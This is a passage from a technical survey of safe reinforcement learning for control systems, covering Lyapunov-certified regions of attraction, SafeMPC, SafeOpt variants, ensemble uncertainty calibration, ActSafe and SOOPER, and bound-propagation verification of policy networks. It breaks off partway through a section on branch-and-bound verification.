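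The number of settings, by contrast, matters a great deal. With 100 values for each setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and eight give 10¹⁶. Even a small policy network has far more settings than that. The one that controlled the pendulum in 2017, with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output, has 1,185 if each unit has the usual constant term. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig describe their algorithm as mostly applicable to low-dimensional problems. They cite both the computation and the difficulty of choosing a suitable GP for a function of many inputs.

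### Certifying a region of states

If the GP models the dynamics instead, the number of policy weights no longer limits the search in this way. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) takes this approach for a fixed policy and a given Lyapunov function v. The algorithm finds the largest set of states with v(x) ≤ c that it can certify, takes a measurement at the most uncertain state in that set, and repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 method also improves the policy as it learns, which is harder because changing the policy changes which states are safe.

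Suppose the system is in state x and takes action u. After n measurements, the error bound gives an upper limit on the value of v at the next state,

uₙ(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v β σ(x, u)

where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. (In this notation, u alone is the action and uₙ is the upper limit.) As before, the system is sure to move downhill if uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x). To extend this from a finite grid to all states, choose the grid so that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, where distance means the sum of the differences along the axes. Let L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the dynamics. Moving from a grid point to a state at most τ away then has these effects:

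- The action changes by at most L_π τ, so state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1) τ.
- The next state changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, and the value of v there by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ.
- The value of v at the current state changes by at most L_v τ.

The drop in v can therefore shrink by at most L_Δv τ between grid points, where

L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

A grid point passes the check if its guaranteed drop is larger than this:

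uₙ(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, with u = π(x)

If every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes, the whole set of states with v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. Grid points very close to the target cannot pass, because v(x) is smaller there than the margin. The analysis therefore treats the condition as met for the initial policy within its known safe set.

Ideally, the algorithm would then look for the policy with the largest certifiable region, but nobody can solve that problem exactly in general. The practical version trains the policy by gradient descent on a sum over the grid states. One part of the sum is the expected cost of the policy according to the GP's mean prediction. The other is a penalty,

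uₙ(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ

which is positive wherever the check fails. Since L_Δv contains L_π, the penalty also discourages policies that react very steeply to small changes of state. After training, the algorithm freezes the policy and searches for the largest c that passes the check. The guarantee comes from this check, so a bad training step cannot make the system unsafe. If the certified region has shrunk, the algorithm can return to the previous policy, which is still safe in its own region.

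An exploratory action only has to keep the next state inside the region, whereas the policy's actions must lower v. The algorithm may therefore try any action u in any state x of the region where uₙ(x, u) ≤ c. From these pairs it picks the one with the widest band, uses the current policy to bring the system to that state, and takes the action. Afterwards the policy can bring the system back towards the target. The new measurement narrows the band nearby, which lets more grid points pass, and the region can grow.

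Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this procedure eventually explores at least as much as an algorithm that starts with the same safe set and with v at the next state known to within ε wherever it can safely go. The proof assumes that the system can reach whichever state in the region the procedure selects for measurement. The practical version, which trains the policy approximately, keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

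In their pendulum experiment, the policy was a neural network and the GP modelled the dynamics. They used the estimated future cost under the current policy as v and stored it as a surface of flat triangles over the two state variables, which made it quick to check that v had the properties the theorem requires. They also computed a conservative upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

After 50 data points, the enlarged certified region still lay inside the true region of attraction, which can be computed for a simulated system. Control had improved drastically, and the pendulum had never fallen. The experiment shows a deep policy learning inside a certified region, though for a system with only two state variables. As in the quadrotor tests, the researchers fixed β at 2. With this choice, the decrease condition holds with high probability at each state separately, but the theorem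 needs it to hold at all states together.

The safety part of the theorem requires Lipschitz-continuous dynamics and a model with a valid error bound. According to the paper, any well-calibrated model will do. Only the exploration proof needs a GP, because it has to show that the error bound shrinks fast enough as data arrive, and no such result is available for most other statistical models. A neural network could therefore replace the GP in the safety proof if someone could supply a valid error bound for it.

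### What the grid costs

The number of weights in the policy does not appear in the grid condition. The policy matters only through its action at each grid point and through L_π, so a network with more than a thousand weights was no obstacle. The dimension of the state does matter, because the grid has to fill the region.

| State variables | Checks at 100 points per axis | Checks if each axis is 87 times finer |
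|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10³⁹ |

At a million checks per second, 10⁴ checks take a hundredth of a second and 10⁸ take less than two minutes, but 10²⁰ would take about three million years. The system can keep running on the last certified policy while the computer looks for a better one, so the checks don't have to finish in real time. This helps with four state variables, which need 10⁸ checks, but not with ten, which need 10²⁰.

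The last column of the table shows the effect of a steeper policy. Suppose L_v = 1 and L_f = 2. A policy with L_π = 10 gives L_Δv = 2 × 11 + 1 = 23, and one with L_π = 1,000 gives 2 × 1,001 + 1 = 2,003. To keep the same safety margin, τ and the grid spacing on every axis must be about 87 times smaller. Even the two-variable pendulum would then need 76 million checks.

On a fixed grid, a steep policy can make the method fail at every point. If both state variables run from −1 to 1, with 100 points each, then τ is 0.02, and the margin L_Δv τ is 0.46 for the first policy and 40 for the second. But v is zero at the target and rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it cannot exceed 2 anywhere in this square. No grid point could therefore pass with the second policy, even with a perfect model of the dynamics.

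Deep networks make this problem worse because the easiest way to bound their steepness is to multiply the bounds for the separate layers. Three layers that can each magnify a difference tenfold give a bound of L_π = 1,000, even if the network as a whole never magnifies differences that much. A tighter estimate of L_π would allow a coarser grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local Lipschitz constants for v, which greatly sped up exploration without weakening the guarantee. For larger systems they suggest refining the grid only where necessary, and many later verifiers of neural networks also avoid uniform grids.

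### Planning a way back

A system can also explore safely if it always has a proven way back to a safe place, even without a certificate for every state it might visit. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduces SafeMPC, an algorithm based on this idea. It assumes a small safe set and a backup controller that can keep the system there indefinitely. For a self-driving car, the backup could be a simple controller that holds the car near the middle of its lane at low speed. At each time step, SafeMPC plans a few actions ahead and accepts only plans that satisfy all constraints on the way and end in the safe set.

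To prove that a plan will succeed, the algorithm must predict several steps ahead with an uncertain model. It encloses the possible states after each step in an ellipsoid. The first step begins from the known current state. Every later step begins from an ellipsoid, and the algorithm computes where a simplified model would take it, with the physics model h replaced by a linear approximation around the centre and the unknown part g by the GP's prediction there. Then it enlarges the result to allow for an error of up to

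βσ + ½ L_∇h l² + L_g l

in each state variable, where l is the distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its furthest point. The first term covers the GP's error at the centre. The second covers the error of the linear approximation, with L_∇h limiting how quickly the slope of h changes. The third allows for the change in g between the centre and the edge, with L_g as the Lipschitz constant of g.

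The error bound holds at all states and actions at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every ellipsoid in every plan contains the state the system would actually reach. A longer plan does not raise the failure probability, but its ellipsoids grow because each step starts from the uncertainty of the one before.

Koller and his co-authors slow this growth by planning corrections as well as actions, so that the action at each step depends on how far the system has strayed from the centre of the ellipsoid. Suppose the uncertainty starts at zero and, without corrections, each step multiplies it by 1.2 and adds 0.05. After five steps it reaches 0.37. If corrections reduce the factor to 0.6, the uncertainty is only 0.12 after five steps and never exceeds 0.125, however long the plan.

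The system takes the first action of its plan and then plans again. If it finds no acceptable new plan, it continues with the remaining actions of the old one and then switches to the backup controller. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts in the safe set and at every later step has either a new plan that leads back there or the rest of an earlier one. It therefore always has a safe action, though a failed search can make it more cautious.

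Koller and colleagues also add a second, longer plan for performance alone, using a model without any guarantee. The two plans must begin with the same action, so the system can pursue a distant goal, such as steering through a bend, while a short return plan still protects it.

The SafeMPC exploration experiment used the simulated pendulum, again with an inaccurate physics model and β = 2. The GP began with 25 measurements from inside the safe set, and the aim was to learn as much as possible about the dynamics. With one-step plans, the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe set, so new measurements soon added little information. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe set, which made the algorithm too cautious, especially at the start. When exploration ran for 200 steps without a reset, four-step plans again worked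 best, and the second plan increased the information gained for every plan length except one step.

The safe set in this test came from the backup controller's true region of attraction, which an engineer would not know for a real machine. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that suitable safe sets are hard to find for general systems, and suggest that methods for learning regions of attraction could, with some additional work, provide them. If that means checking states on a grid, the computational burden of the grid returns, though perhaps only for a small area.

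SafeMPC needs no grid, unlike the usual form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes safe sets over the whole state space. An ellipsoid for ten state variables consists of ten numbers and a ten-by-ten matrix, which a computer can handle easily. As the number of variables grows, the plans become too cautious long before they take too much computation. The error bound gives a separate limit for each variable, and these limits form a box. An ellipsoid that encloses an n-dimensional box of the same proportions has to reach √n times as far along each axis. This factor is 1.4 for the pendulum and 3.2 for ten variables, and it applies at every step of the plan.

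### Searching more settings

Several algorithms try to extend safe tuning beyond a handful of settings. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists many algorithms based on SafeOpt. One replaces the grid with a particle swarm, a group of candidate points that move through the space of settings in search of good values. Another, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting.

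SafeLineBO, from *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), has handled the largest number of settings. It splits the problem into a sequence of one-dimensional searches and solves each safely. A line needs perhaps 100 candidate points, whereas a grid with 100 values for each of 40 settings would need 10⁸⁰. On SwissFEL, a free-electron laser in Switzerland, SafeLineBO tuned up to 40 settings to increase the energy of the laser pulses while satisfying safety constraints. That is a lot for a real machine, but a small policy network has about thirty times as many weights.

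Tokmak and colleagues (2025) divided the grid. Their algorithm estimates the norm in small cubes around the combinations of settings it has already tried, and each cube has its own grid. With eight settings, a single grid of 6,561 points has only three values per setting, at 0, 0.5 and 1 if the range is from 0 to 1. With the kernel and length scale they normally use, the correlation between neighbouring points along an axis is then about 0.002, so a safe result at one point gives almost no information about the next. In a cube a tenth as wide, the same number of points gives a correlation of 0.78.

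The two algorithms performed differently when the researchers tuned constants added to the actions of deep RL policies, six for a running robot and eight for a four-legged one. SafeOpt barely explored, even with a small norm limit that should have made it explore more, which the researchers attribute to its coarse grid. The new algorithm improved the reward in both cases. This kind of method can adapt a trained deep policy to changed conditions, but it does not train one, because the network weights stay fixed.

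Even with a finer grid, SafeOpt can also only reach settings that are connected to its starting point through other safe settings. If unsafe settings separate two safe regions, it never finds the one it didn't start in, even if the best setting is there. GoSafe can cross such gaps, but it has to explore a grid over states and settings together, which is already difficult with more than three dimensions.

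*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) searches for safe settings outside the known safe set without needing a grid over the states. It first explores like SafeOpt and records every state the machine passes through and the settings in use. The rest of that run was safe, and what happens after a given state does not depend on how the machine got there, so the same settings can serve as a backup policy from that state. In a second phase, the algorithm tries settings outside the safe set. It measures the state at short intervals and switches to a recorded backup as soon as it can no longer guarantee that the machine will stay in safe states until the next measurement. If a run ends without such a switch, its settings are safe, and the algorithm can explore the region around them.

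This argument works only for constraints that apply to each state separately, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. With a limit on total cost, the parts of the trajectory before and after the switch could each stay within the limit but exceed it together. The method also requires knowing how far the machine can move between two measurements, which Sukhija and his co-authors admit can be hard to estimate.

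Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt in simulation and on a real robot arm with seven joints, where it performed considerably better than SafeOpt. The angles and speeds of seven joints already make 14 state variables, far too many for GoSafe or for the grid of the 2017 method. GoSafeOpt can handle more state variables, but the settings must still come from a finite list and a GP must still predict the outcome for each of them, so the obstacle to tuning a whole network remains.

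Dimension also limits more recent theory. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* handles systems with random disturbances and needs no prior model of the dynamics. It learns which controls are safe and for how long, and it can begin with very short runs from a safe starting state. It also learns when the system can return to its starting conditions, so it can repeat an experiment. The proof requires the probability distribution of the state to have a smoothness index greater than half the number of state variables. The index is roughly how many times a function can be differentiated. A system with two state variables, like the one the researchers tested, needs an index above 1, and a system with 45 needs an index above 22.5.

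## Replacing the Gaussian process with a neural network model

A neural network has practical advantages over a GP, although a safety proof would still need a valid error bound. A GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. GPs also work poorly with long inputs, such as the 45 numbers that describe the race car. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) showed that neural network models could compete with GPs in control tasks, and that these models matched the final performance of leading model-free methods while learning much faster.

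A neural network lacks the formulas that give a GP its standard deviation σ and multiplier β. An ordinary network returns only a prediction, so a separate method must provide a measure of its error.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

The most common source of μ and σ is a deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes training several networks with the same architecture on the same data, but with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order in which each network is given the data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but they may differ elsewhere. The average of their predictions is μ, and the standard deviation is σ. If five networks predict that the pendulum will lean by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, σ is 0.06 degrees. If they predict 1, 4, −2, 3 and 0 degrees, σ is 2.1 degrees.

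In an ensemble dynamics model, each network usually returns a variance as well as a prediction. The variance describes random disturbances, which more data cannot remove, while the disagreement between networks is supposed to show what the model has not yet learned. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls this kind of ensemble a particularly successful architecture for model-based RL.

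A *Bayesian neural network* starts instead from a probability distribution over the weights. Data make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and σ is the spread of the predictions over the probable settings. The exact calculation is infeasible for a network of useful size, so people approximate it. One approximation, dropout, switches off random units and measures how much the output varies. Even an exact calculation would assume that the machine was drawn at random from a population of possible machines, so Fiedler and colleagues' objection to this assumption for GPs would also apply here.

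### Calibration on average and at every state

A σ that is large in roughly the right places is not enough for a safety proof. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *well calibrated* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its prediction of every state variable is within β standard deviations of the truth at every state and action and after every learning episode. A GP meets this definition if the norm limit holds. For other models, such as Bayesian neural networks, *ActSafe* suggests recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's uncertainty to fit held-out data.

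The algorithm in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recalibrates its model after each episode. It sets aside a tenth of the data, trains an ensemble of five neural networks on the rest, and then searches between 0.01 and 100 for the number that minimises the average calibration error. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already applied recalibration to ensembles of this type. According to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), a bound on the RKHS norm provides the calibration assumed in proofs, while for neural networks one can recalibrate the one-step-ahead predictions.

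Recalibration makes the band right on average, over states like those in the data. If the band misses the true value at 1% of such states, a run of 1,000 steps will pass through about ten of them, but the definition above allows none. The policy also influences which states the system visits. An algorithm that searches for high reward will favour policies that look good because the model is wrong, so the model's errors at the states it visits will not be representative of its errors on the data.

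*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports evidence that a model's average fit to the data is a poor predictor of how well the resulting controller performs. In experiments by Lambert and colleagues in 2020, the correlation between fit and the controller's reward was as low as 0.07 on a simulated running robot, and deliberate changes to a model could halve the reward without worsening the fit. The survey concludes that a fully principled treatment of calibration away from the data is still an open problem. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) had also called this a challenging open question, and used an ensemble as a heuristic.

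A larger β does not solve the problem either. If all five networks make the same wrong prediction, σ is zero, and the band excludes the true value however large β is.

### Uncertainty away from the training data

Safe exploration depends on the model's uncertainty at and beyond the edge of the data, where there is little theoretical reason to trust an ensemble. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) notes that classical ensembles of small models have well-founded measures of uncertainty, but that the intuitions behind these measures seem to fail for models with more weights than data points.

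*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) works out a simple case, a linear model with more weights than measurements. Training by gradient descent changes the weights only in the directions that the measured inputs cover. In every other direction, each member of the ensemble keeps its random starting weights. If these have standard deviation α, the members' predictions at a new input x have standard deviation

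α · (length of the part of x in directions without data)

The exact Bayesian answer has the same form, with the prior's standard deviation τ in place of α. The ensemble therefore detects where data are missing, but the size of its uncertainty depends on α, a training setting. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, its uncertainty band is a tenth of the correct width. Held-out data may not reveal this, because the members agree at inputs that lie entirely in the directions covered by the training data, whatever α is.

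Larger models can also look more certain than they should. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) examines ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Averaging within each member makes the members more alike, and their disagreement tends to zero as they grow. In the paper's test with random forests, which average many decision trees, disagreement between forests fell steadily as each forest gained trees. If a large network acts like an average of many smaller ones, the same could happen to a deep ensemble.

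Experiments outside control show similar problems. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) compared deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and a form of dropout on a simple physical system. When the quantity being predicted exceeded its training range, every model kept predicting values near the top of that range. All three methods underestimated their uncertainty when an input was far enough outside its training range.

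*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained several models of turbulent flow on one part of the input space and tested them on the rest. An exact GP gave the best uncertainty estimates, and a deep ensemble came second, ahead of dropout and two other approximations. But the ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data, where a safe exploration algorithm takes most of its new measurements. Results from particular tasks don't show that every ensemble fails this way, but a safety proof would have to rule such failures out.

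### Very wide networks

One line of theory does give networks a GP-like error bound. Write f(z, w) for the output of a network with input z and weights w. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, the output is close to

f(z, w₀) + ∇f(z, w₀) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. This approximation is linear in the weights, and the similarity between two inputs depends on

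k(z, z′) = ∇f(z, w₀) · ∇f(z′, w₀)

The function k is the *neural tangent kernel*. As the layers become infinitely wide, with suitably scaled weights, k stops depending on the random starting weights and stays fixed during training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls this one of the first rigorous links between gradient-based training and the theory of kernels and GPs.

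An engineer could then put k into the GP formulas for μ and σ and use the known results for β. The band would be valid if the true dynamics had an RKHS norm of at most B relative to k. The engineer would still have to find B, now for a kernel determined by a network architecture rather than by a choice about smoothness. The σ would also have to come from the GP formula, because ensemble disagreement would still depend on the scale of the starting weights.

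Networks used in practice do not behave like this. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, point out that current results require networks to be orders of magnitude wider than they are deep. They tested wide practical architectures and found that the theory does not predict their behaviour in several areas, including uncertainty estimates.

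*Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) gives some of the reasons why real networks differ from their linear approximations. Real networks have finite width, and regularisation, which penalises certain weights, pushes them away from their starting values. Large learning rates and momentum, a common way to speed up training, do the same. In the paper's experiments, these techniques made the real network perform better than its linear approximation. Unlike a fixed kernel, a network can also learn useful features of its input, such as the combination of speed and steering angle at which a car begins to slide. Engineers choose networks largely for this ability, but the tangent-kernel bound applies only when training barely changes the features.

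### Safety across sampled dynamics

Sampling-Based Safe RL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, was designed so that a GP proof and a neural network version could share the same basic method. Ideally, a policy would meet the cost limit for every system inside the error band. Nobody can check infinitely many systems, so the algorithm checks M of them:

1. Before learning starts, it draws M random functions from the GP. Each is a complete candidate for the dynamics.
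2. Before each episode, it clips every candidate to the current error band. Wherever a candidate lies above μ + βσ or below μ − βσ, the algorithm moves it to the nearest edge.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost, on every candidate, is below the limit by at least a margin Δ. The policy must also visit sufficiently uncertain states, so that the run provides useful data.
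4. It runs the policy on the real system and updates the GP.

If no policy can meet the exploration requirement within the safety constraint, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best policy it can find without that requirement.

The proof needs just one candidate that lies within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics at every input. Clipping cannot spoil this candidate, because if the band contains the truth, clipping can only move a candidate closer to it. The margin then covers the remaining difference:

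Δ = ζ √d · T² C / σ_w

Here d is the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the largest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the random disturbances. The two systems' next states differ by at most ζ√d before the disturbance. Because the disturbance blurs the next state, this difference changes the expected future cost by at most ζ√d · TC/σ_w. Summing this over T steps gives the formula, so the margin has to be larger when there is less noise.

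If a policy meets the limit with this margin on all M candidates, it does so on the close one and therefore meets the original limit on the real system. The band and the search for a close candidate each fail with probability at most δ, so the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The required number of candidates comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025). Let e^(−φ) be the probability that a random function from a GP with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The true dynamics may differ from the prior model by a function of norm up to B, which can reduce the chance of a close match by a factor of e^(−B²/2). All d state variables must match at once, so one candidate succeeds with probability at least exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)). For the chance that all M fail to be at most δ, it is enough that

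M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

With δ = 0.01 and φ = 2, this gives:

| State variables d | Candidates if B = 1 | Candidates if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 682 | 14,000 |
| 7 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 45 | 3 × 10⁴⁹ | 7 × 10⁷⁸ |

The race car has seven state variables, and its 45 numbers also include earlier states and actions. The middle row would apply to a GP that predicts only the next values of the seven state variables, and the last row to one that treats all 45 numbers as unknown.

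The table holds φ fixed only for illustration, but φ depends on the kernel and rises as ζ shrinks, and the theorem requires a very small ζ. For example, if the known safe policy stays below the limit by 1, Δ must be less than 1. With two state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and σ_w = 0.1, ζ must then be less than 0.000007. Even at a single input, a random function with standard deviation 1 has only about a 6 in a million chance of being within 0.000007 of zero, so φ is at least 12. With B = 1, the formula then gives about 400 billion candidates instead of 682.

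Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and describe it as a worst case for a very general class of problems. In practice, they found that far fewer candidates were enough.

### Thirty samples, then five networks

The experiments on the simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks used 30 candidates. In the two-variable example with φ = 2, the formula guarantees only an 18% probability that at least one of 30 candidates is close. The main experiments also drew a new random value at each step, whereas the proof requires following one function throughout a run. A separate comparison drew functions once and then clipped them, as in the proof, and neither task produced a violation over five random seeds. A third variant, which drew new functions after each update, slightly exceeded the limit on the cart-pole task.

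These results support testing a policy on several possible systems, especially since using the GP's mean alone led to violations. But with so few candidate systems, the theorem does not explain why the runs were safe.

For the race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of five networks. The car had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. It received new commands 60 times a second, with delays in both steering and measurement. They first recorded 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the ensemble on them. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and they repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15 per episode, which allowed minor contact with the tyres.

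The algorithm applies the cost limit to each of the five networks separately. This is stricter than the common practice of choosing a network at random for each simulated step. Suppose one network predicts poor grip and the others predict good grip. Random switching mostly simulates a car with good grip, but the stricter method requires the policy to be safe on a car with poor grip throughout the bend.

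The car improved on its original policy and kept its cost within the limit. A version that averaged the five networks' cost predictions incurred higher costs during learning. In a simulated cart-pole test, five networks were also enough to stay safe, and larger ensembles kept the cost further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

Vignola and colleagues state that the neural network version is a heuristic and that the GP theorems do not apply to it. The proof requires a candidate within ζ of the true dynamics, and nothing ensures that any of the five trained networks is that close. The evidence for safety is therefore the experiment, which ran 225 episodes on one car. Even if all of them had been independent runs of one fixed policy and none had exceeded the limit, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.3%, with 95% confidence.

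### Penalising uncertainty or falling back

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes Lipschitz-continuous dynamics with a bounded RKHS norm, Gaussian noise and some policies that are safe from the start. ActSafe first runs the safe policies that lead to the most uncertain states, which enlarges the set of policies it can prove safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. The theorem also guarantees that ActSafe finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach, but the required number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by 64 or more.

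The exact algorithm must find the worst system in the error band for each policy, which is too hard in continuous spaces. The deep version instead adds a penalty of λ times the disagreement within an ensemble to the predicted cost of each step. Earlier work had shown that a suitable λ makes the result an upper bound on the true cost, but As and colleagues chose λ by hand.

ActSafe tested its neural network version on simulated robots that learned from camera images, with policies of 750,000 weights. The method broke the cost limit much less often than the methods it was compared with, but earned somewhat less reward. In three harder navigation tasks, it exceeded the limit once. In another test, a robot was trained in one simulator and moved to another with different motor gearing and floor friction. Without the penalty and the special optimiser used to enforce the limit, the robot did not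 always stay safe after the move.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) relies on a cautious policy known to be safe. At each step, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the system takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. For example, ignoring SOOPER's discounting of later costs, suppose the limit is 15, the cost so far is 6 and the predicted future cost is 5. An uncertainty penalty of 3 brings the total to 14, so the action is allowed, but a penalty of 5 brings it to 16, so it is not.

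Wendl and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, if the model is well calibrated and the cautious policy is safe for every system the prior model allows. They also prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy, while ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward after exploration.

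The theorem again sets the penalty to λ times the model's uncertainty and gives a formula for λ. For seven state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, β = 17.2, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost and kernel value of 1, λ is about 62,000. With a penalty this large, even a tiny uncertainty would put the cautious policy in control. The experiments instead used chosen values of λ and took the uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble. In one test, larger values of λ kept the cost within the limit more reliably but gave less reward.

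The deep version stayed within the limit in all five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also did this when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1. On the real race car, with five random seeds, it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and met the cost limit throughout. It used the cautious policy less often as it learned.

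All three deep versions keep the structure of their algorithm but replace both the calibrated model and the guaranteed safe start:

| Algorithm | Safe start in the theorem | Start of the deep version | Use of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-Based Safe RL (Vignola and colleagues) | A policy that is safe, with a margin, on every system the prior allows | Recorded data, from a safe policy on the race car | Cost limit on each network |
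| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | A set of safe policies | 200,000 steps of practice in which costs do not count | Penalty on disagreement |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A policy that is safe on every system the prior allows | A policy trained in simulation or on recorded data | Penalty in the rule for switching policies |

ActSafe departs most clearly from its theorem during the practice period, when the robot may behave unsafely. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network and no other prior knowledge. SOOPER has the advantage that its cautious policy can be safe even if the ensemble is poor. But if the ensemble underestimates the danger, SOOPER may switch to the cautious policy too late to keep the cost within the limit.

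### A limit on average cost

These three theorems treat control as a constrained decision process and bound only the expected cost of an episode, so even with a perfectly calibrated model, they would not guarantee that the system avoids every unsafe state.

A limit of zero on the expected cost would rule out any violation. As and colleagues set this limit in their pendulum experiment, where a cost arose only above a certain angular speed. But all three proofs assume Gaussian disturbances, under which the pendulum always has some chance of exceeding that speed, so no policy could have an expected cost of zero. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both leave constraints on individual states to future work.

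## Proving what a trained policy network will do

A policy network's weights are fixed after training, so engineers can examine the policy before it controls a real machine. The simplest check is whether any input in a given set can lead the policy to a forbidden action in a single decision. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states this as the requirement that, for every input in a set X of possible inputs, the network's output must lie outside a set P of unsafe outputs.

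Marzari and colleagues describe a robot that navigates with a lidar (a laser range sensor). Its policy network computes a score for each of three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, forward must never have the highest score. Here X contains the sensor readings for that situation and every reading that noise could turn them into. Because X is infinite, trials alone cannot prove that forward never has the highest score.

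### Bounding the output of a network

Verifiers deal with infinite sets by *bound propagation*: they push the whole set through the network layer by layer and obtain limits that hold for every input in it. Most of the networks they handle consist of ReLU units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(y) = max(0, y). Two of these units are enough to compute an absolute value:

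|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method tracks an interval for each unit. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is valid but too loose to prove the claim. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers also gives a loose bound, allowing |x| a slope as steep as 2 when its true slope is never steeper than 1.

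Linear bounds keep the connection to x. If the input y of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. With l = −1 and u = 1 it equals (y + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

|x| ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the upper limit is exact. The lower limit depends on α. If both units have the same α, the lower limit is αx − αx = 0, which is also exact. If the first unit has α = 1 and the second has α = 0, the lower limit is x, which can be as low as −1.

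Another remedy is to split the interval at 0, which makes even the simple interval method exact. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always zero and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The other half works the same way. In general, a unit whose input cannot change sign over the set is linear there and adds no error to the bound.

For deeper networks, the verifier works backwards from the output, as Li, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). To find a lower limit, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with the lower line if the unit's weight in the output is positive, and with the upper line if the weight is negative. It then writes the inputs of those units in terms of the layer before, and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. Each pass takes about as much computation as a gradient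 in training. But the lines depend on the bounds l and u for each unit, so the verifier must first bound every unit the same way, treating it as the output.

### Splitting until the bounds suffice

A bound that is too loose leaves the question open. Splitting the set makes the bounds tighter, and *branch and bound* does this only where necessary. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, applies it to control problems. The engineer first expresses the requirement as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. For the lidar robot, F would be the larger of the left and right scores minus the forward score. The verifier then takes three steps:

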